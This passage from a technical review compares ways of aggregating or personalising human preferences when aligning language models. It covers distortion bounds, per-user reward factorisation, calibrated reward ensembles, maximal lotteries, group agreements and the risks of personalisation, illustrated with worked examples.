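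| κ | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Best guarantee, D | Upper bound for standard training, D² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

More reliable choices make the guarantee worse, because a person who almost never errs reveals little about how strongly they feel.

To see where D comes from, let κ be 5 and suppose 2.5% of people score one special response at 1 and everything else at 0. The other 97.5% score the special response at 0 and everything else at 0.01. Every comparison then splits almost exactly 50–50, so the special response can't be identified from the data, even though its average score is 0.025, about two and a half times that of any other response.

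The ratio is large here mainly because all the averages are tiny. Choosing the wrong response lowers the average by only 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the others score the ordinary responses at 0.5 instead, comparisons split evenly when 46% of people favour the special response. The ratio then falls to 1.7, but the loss rises to 0.19. A developer who cares about the size of the loss should therefore not judge a method by its distortion alone.

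Standard training can do much worse when the model must stay close to its original behaviour. Gölz and colleagues use an example with three responses, X, Y and Z, which we can work through with κ set to 10. Suppose one person in 1,000 scores Y at 1 and both X and Z at 0, while everyone else scores X at 0.1, Y at 0 and Z at 1. X's average score is about 100 times Y's. But if Z appears in the comparisons over 1,100 times as often as X or Y, the fitted rewards mostly reflect how X and Y do against Z, and Y does slightly better because its one supporter in 1,000 almost always chooses it over Z.

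This would be harmless if the model could write Z. But if the original model almost never writes Z, the limit on how far training can move the model leaves a choice between X and Y, and training favours Y. The distortion of standard training can then grow exponentially with κ, and it is unbounded if developers choose the two responses in each pair in a correlated way. Nash learning still guarantees D. The example requires a large mismatch between the responses in the comparisons and those the original model writes, and we don't know how badly standard training can do when they match.

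Collecting more comparisons from each person doesn't by itself improve the guarantee. Gölz and colleagues prove that D remains a lower bound for any method that rarely chooses a response that loses every majority contest. Standard training and Nash learning are both such methods. To do better, a method would have to use the connections between one person's answers and sometimes choose a response that majorities reject.

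A result can also be good on average but poor for a particular group. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) achieves the bound D for every group at once, even when groups overlap. Each user still makes only one comparison, but the system must know which groups the user belongs to and may respond differently to each combination of groups. The number of users needed grows only logarithmically with the number of groups, but in inverse proportion to the smallest group's share of users.

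Brodkey and colleagues also show that D is the best possible guarantee if group membership is unrelated to preferences. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite response and the model is allowed to write it, the group's distortion approaches 1. They tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person. The worst-served group's distortion averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning.

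## What is gained and lost by keeping several vectors?

A developer can keep several preference vectors and use different ones for different people, instead of combining everyone's preferences into one. This should suit users better if their preferences differ and the developer can measure the differences. The evidence that it works for real users is mixed so far. Keeping several vectors also doesn't settle what to do when a single decision affects many people.

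### One vector per user

Training a separate reward model for each user typically takes thousands of that user's comparisons. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, need far fewer because their users share the same features and differ only in their weights. They call the shared features base rewards, and learn them from data in which many users judged the same pairs of responses:

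1. Make a table with a row for each user and a column for each pair, and record which response each user chose.
2. Find a few numbers for each user and a few for each pair whose dot products approximate the table.
3. Refine these numbers with Bradley–Terry fitting, and train a neural network to compute the base rewards of any response.
4. For a new user, keep the network fixed and learn only the weights. After each answer, ask about the pair whose score difference is still most uncertain.

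This takes 10 to 20 questions per user. In simulations, 15 questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones.

The individual weights have no fixed meaning, because different base rewards can describe the same preferences. If the base rewards are detail and caution, Ben's weights are (0, 1). If they are "detail plus caution" and "detail minus caution", his weights are (0.5, −0.5), but his score for each response doesn't change.

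Shenfeld and colleagues tested the method on 28 volunteers, who each chose between two answers to 30 prompts. The method set each volunteer's weights from the first 15 choices. In the other 15, volunteers preferred the personalised answer to the default answer from GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). This is encouraging, especially since the base rewards came from simulated users. But the volunteers didn't compare the personalised answers with answers adjusted to the group's average preferences, so part of the gain may come from changes that nearly all of them liked.

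Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-efficient Personalization of Large Language Model Alignment with Multidimensional User Preference Data*, ask fewer questions by computing what is in effect a feasibility region for one user. If every vector in the region clearly ranks one response above another, their algorithm drops the lower one. It then asks about a pair on which vectors in the region strongly disagree. For example, Cal's four earlier choices left only directions between 107° and 212°, all of which give detail a negative weight, so we needn't ask Cal about a pair that differs only in detail. But some of these directions give caution a positive weight and others a negative one, so a question about caution would be useful. The algorithm also ignores a new choice if every vector in the region clearly contradicts it. This is a sensible guard against slips, but it would also ignore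 choices that reflect a real change of mind.

The developer must also turn each user's vector into suitable responses, and retraining a language model for every user would be too expensive. In *Spectral Souping*, Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026) instead train one specialised model for each base reward. They then blend the models' scores for each possible next word, using weights learned for each user. They prove a limit on how much worse the blend can be than a model trained for that user alone. This limit can stay above zero even when some combination of the specialised models would match the user's ideal model exactly.

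### Blending a few typical vectors

Another way to save data is to describe each user as a blend of a few typical users. *PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) learns a small number of prototypes from everyone's choices. Each user gets one nonnegative weight per prototype, and the weights sum to one. In one version, a neural network computes each prototype's preference vector from the prompt, so a user's preferences can vary with the prompt.

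Suppose the prototypes are Ana's and Cal's vectors. A blend of 4/9 Ana and 5/9 Cal gives (0, 0.33), which ranks every pair of responses the same way Ben does. This blend is a third as long as Ben's vector, so it underestimates how reliably he chooses, predicting that he picks B over A 58% of the time instead of 73%. No blend gives caution a negative weight, so the model can't represent Dan, who dislikes warnings. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method won't work for new users who fall outside the range of the prototypes.

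They tested it on summaries of Reddit posts. After 10 comparisons from each new user, it predicted 91.6% of their choices, while a standard model trained on everyone's choices predicted 55.4%. The gain was so large partly because the dataset's preferences were artificial. The majority always preferred longer summaries and the minority always preferred shorter ones, so users differed in one simple way. When Shashidhar and colleagues used workers' real choices between Reddit summaries, separate models for two groups gained only about one percentage point.

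Chen and colleagues also used a large dataset of people's choices between AI-generated images. Their model could beat the best earlier one with a single prototype, and so with no personalisation. They suggest that strict instructions to annotators had made the choices in such datasets too uniform for personalisation to matter.

### Do real users need their own vectors?

Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, tested this more directly. They write each user's weights as the population's shared weights plus a personal deviation, and fit both. They then set every deviation to zero and measure how much accuracy the model loses. The table compares their results with Chen and colleagues':

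| Whose choices | Comparisons per user | Accuracy, one shared reward | Accuracy, own weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| New users who judge summaries by length (Chen and colleagues) | 10 | 55% | 92% |
| 60 simulated users with opposed tastes (Eldagla and colleagues) | 240 on average | 52% | 91% |
| 200 real users in Community Alignment (Eldagla and colleagues) | 225 (median) | 67% | 67% |

For the real users, removing the deviations changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. Personalisation didn't help even the 37 users with at least 250 comparisons each. The researchers also tried learning deviations for 60 new users from 5, 10, 25 or 50 comparisons. This was never more accurate than using the shared weights, and with five comparisons it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points. Personalisation also showed no benefit on *PRISM*, a dataset with about 1,000 usable participants.

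Some earlier evidence for personalisation was wrong. Eldagla and colleagues found a fault in the released code for LoRe, a well-known method that also gives each user weights on shared base rewards. The code stored chosen responses as plain text but rejected ones as lists, so brackets and quotation marks revealed which response the user rejected. Fixing this reduced the method's accuracy from about 98% to about 59%.

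These results don't show that real users want the same things. When the researchers planted strong opposing preferences in the *PRISM* data, their method found them, and accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. But because they planted those preferences in the features, the test can't show whether the features capture what people disagree about. The features came from a reward model that scores each response the same for everyone, and that model may have lost some of this information. Wojtowicz and colleagues' fitted vectors for Community Alignment differed widely, but some of that variation may be error.

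A personal vector estimated from little data can be worse than none. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) criticises existing methods for storing a user's weights as a single estimate without recording how uncertain it is. A developer who knew the uncertainty could use the shared weights until a user had answered enough questions.

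Comparisons also may not be the best source of information about a user. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) ranks candidate texts using a user's history, such as past reviews, and does about as well as the strongest method trained on labelled comparisons that it tested. However, *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) finds that a user profile helps with some underlying models but not others.

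### Rewards that vote like the population

If the developer doesn't know who made each choice, they can still keep several rewards that together reproduce how people disagree. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) gives each reward in an ensemble a share of the vote. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the rewards that score the first one higher have a combined share equal to the share of people who prefer it. The calibration error is the average squared difference between the two shares.

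An ensemble that gives Ana's vector one-third of the vote and Ben's two-thirds is perfectly calibrated on the three painkiller responses, because Ben and Cal rank them the same way. But Ana's and Ben's vectors both score (1, 0.5) above (0, 0.2), and Cal's doesn't. The ensemble therefore predicts 100% support for the first response in that pair, while actual support is 67%, a squared error of 0.11.

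A good ensemble can be small even for a huge population. Suppose we pick k people at random and give their rewards equal votes. If a share p of the population prefers the first response, the expected squared error is

p(1 − p)/k ≤ 1/(4k).

Twenty-five rewards are therefore enough for an average error of 0.01, whether there are a thousand people or a billion. But the developer can't observe people's full rewards, and finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble from the pairwise shares is computationally intractable in general, even for a single prompt. Halpern and colleagues therefore build the ensemble one reward at a time, training each new reward to correct the remaining errors and then readjusting all the shares. Several people must judge each pair, but the method doesn't need their identities.

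They tested ensembles of up to eight rewards on four datasets, one of which used model-generated scores instead of human choices. Two to four rewards were enough to beat the best possible single reward at predicting how people would split on new prompts. The single reward was easy to beat because they treated it as predicting that everyone would choose the higher-scoring response. If 60% of people prefer A, such a reward has a squared error of at least 0.16. Two rewards that always disagree and have equal votes would predict a 50–50 split, with an error of only 0.01. This ensemble gives no information about which response people prefer, yet it beats the single reward on any pair where the majority is smaller than 75%. Average majorities in the four datasets ranged from 63% to 84%. A single Bradley–Terry reward can also predict a 60–40 split if we read its score gap as a probability.

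The developer can train a language model on each reward in the ensemble. The system can then show the user several models' answers, merge those answers into one, choose the model that best fits the user's stated preference, or pick a model at random in proportion to its share. Random choice preserves variety across many requests, which may be useful for fiction, but two people who ask the same medical question could get different advice.

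Pairwise calibration also doesn't guarantee that the ensemble's top-ranked responses match people's first choices. As we saw with Kim and colleagues' rule, the pairwise splits among Ana, Ben and Cal don't rule out C being someone's first choice. A perfectly calibrated ensemble could therefore include a reward that ranks C first, and a system that picks rewards at random would then sometimes write C.

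### Choosing a lottery over responses

Nash learning from human feedback combines people's choices using the share of people who prefer one response to the other in each pair, rather than preference vectors. For a fixed list of responses, and without a penalty for moving away from the original model, it returns a maximal lottery. This is a probability distribution over the responses that no other distribution beats on average when people compare a response drawn from each.

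Suppose 40% of users are like Ana, 35% like Cal and 25% like Dan, and they vote on P, Q and R, which form a Condorcet cycle. P beats Q by 65% to 35%, a margin of 30 points. Q beats R by 50 points, and R beats P by 20. In a three-way cycle, each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so the maximal lottery is:

| Response | Margin between the other two | Probability |
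|---|---|---|
| P | 50 | 50% |
| Q | 20 | 20% |
| R | 30 | 30% |

We can check this by comparing the lottery with a policy that always writes P. The lottery draws Q 20% of the time and loses by 30 points, and it draws R 30% of the time and wins by 20 points. These cancel out, and the same happens against policies that always write Q or always write R.

When there are too many possible responses to list, Nash learning trains a language model against versions of itself, adjusting it to produce responses that people would prefer to its opponent's.

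Nash learning gives a mix of responses only when no response beats all the others. Ben and Cal both prefer B to A and C, so the maximal lottery for Ana, Ben and Cal always picks B. If 51% of people prefer one of two answers, Nash learning always gives that answer. It therefore avoids breaking a cycle arbitrarily but, unlike a random choice from a calibrated ensemble, doesn't give minorities a share of the responses. It also only partly avoids the paraphrase problem. According to Halpern and colleagues' 2026 survey, exact copies of a response don't affect a maximal lottery, but near-copies can, however similar they are.

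### Several agreements instead of one

People who can't all agree may still agree in groups. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026) describes each person by a list of weights on values and a table of how well each option serves each value, so people can disagree about the features as well as the weights. Each person also has a tolerance, which limits how far an agreement may be from their own view.

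The algorithm first links people whose views are within each other's tolerance. At every step, each person's position moves towards those of the people they are linked to, but also back towards their original view. The algorithm then removes links between people who have moved too far apart and adds links between people who have become close enough. Each connected group eventually reaches a common set of weights and a common table. With a tolerance of 60° for our three users, Ben and Cal would be linked because their vectors are 53° apart, while Ana, whose vector is 90° from Ben's, would be on her own. Ben and Cal could agree on the vector halfway between theirs, at 117°, which still ranks the painkiller responses B, C, A.

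The researchers applied the method to 876 participants in a consultation on energy policy in the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân. Setting the tolerance at the median distance between participants produced eight groups with very different rankings of the six policies. One group's favourite policy was making the municipality a supplier of sustainable energy for the whole country, which another group ranked last. Participants' weights were generally closer to their group's agreement than to a single agreement for everyone. In a second test, on values surveys from 36 European countries, the same rule produced two groups, one more religious and one more permissive.

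Eight agreements unsurprisingly fit people better than one. Deciding how many there should be is harder and depends on the tolerance. A lower tolerance split the Dutch participants into 45 groups, many with only one person, while higher ones gave three groups or one. The researchers calculated these tolerances from the distances between people, without asking anyone how far they would compromise. The municipality can learn from the groups who disagrees and about what, but not which energy policy to adopt.

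### When one decision must serve everyone

The main limit of personalisation, as the energy consultation shows, is that some decisions have to be made once for everyone. A municipality has one energy policy, a donor heart goes to one patient, and a driverless car can't follow a different rule for each pedestrian it might hit. Even if we knew everyone's preference vectors perfectly, we would still have to combine them in such cases. The same problem arises when a chatbot writes something for a group, such as a leaflet for all of a pharmacy's customers.

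Answers to one person can also affect others. If Ana asks how to make a dangerous chemical, her neighbours have a stake in the answer, so the developer can't just use her zero weight on caution. It needs a rule that applies to every user, and people will disagree about how strict that rule should be. Halpern and colleagues accept, in the paper on calibrated ensembles, that people may share a standard of safety even when they disagree about other things. One reward may be enough for safety if they do, but otherwise the developer has to aggregate their views on it.

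Every personalised system also needs a default for new users. Chen and colleagues suggest starting with the average of the existing users' weights. For Ana, Ben and Cal, this is (0.07, 0.53), so a new user with Ana's preferences would initially get B, the response they like least. Eldagla and colleagues use the shared weights for new users and penalise large deviations from them, which keeps users with few comparisons close to the population's vector. How that vector weighs different people therefore matters most to new and infrequent users. In Eldagla and colleagues' fitting method, users influence the shared weights in proportion to how many comparisons they contribute, so the default mostly reflects the people who contributed the most.

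### Harmful preferences and echo chambers

Some people want things that a developer shouldn't provide, such as insults aimed at a minority. A single vector gives such preferences little influence if few people hold them, but a personal vector could satisfy them completely. The usual reply is to personalise within limits. If the base rewards cover only acceptable qualities and no weight can be negative, users can choose how much they care about each quality but can't reverse any. This rule would stop someone from rewarding cruelty by giving kindness a negative weight, but it would also prevent Dan from asking for fewer warnings, which is usually harmless. Eldagla and colleagues allow negative weights so that one user can like what another dislikes.

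Halpern and colleagues propose removing rewards from a calibrated ensemble if they disagree with the population unusually often. They prove that removing these outliers need not worsen calibration much, but the guarantee is weak at realistic levels of disagreement. Suppose the best single reward disagrees with a random person on 25% of pairs, and the ensemble's calibration error is 0.01. One version of the theorem then covers only rewards that disagree with people on more than 97.5% of pairs, and those rewards could still hold up to two-thirds of the vote. Unpopularity is also a poor test of harm, because removing unpopular rewards could discard a harmless minority taste while keeping a prejudice that most people share.

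The other common worry, which Halpern and colleagues raise in their 2026 survey, is that personalisation could narrow the information people see and reinforce their existing views. A high win rate doesn't rule this out, since users may prefer an answer because it agrees with them. Shenfeld and colleagues' volunteers each judged 30 pairs of answers, which could show what they liked but not whether personalised answers would change their views over time.

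Halpern and colleagues argue in the paper on ensembles that a small set of rewards reduces the risk because the system can't tailor itself to every individual. This helps only if users see answers based on more than one of the rewards. A system with four viewpoints could still show each user the same one every day. Presenting several answers together would be a better safeguard, at least on contested questions, though users would have more to read. A developer could also personalise the length and style of answers but not their factual claims. Ana would then get more detail than Cal, but both would be told which painkillers are dangerous to take together.
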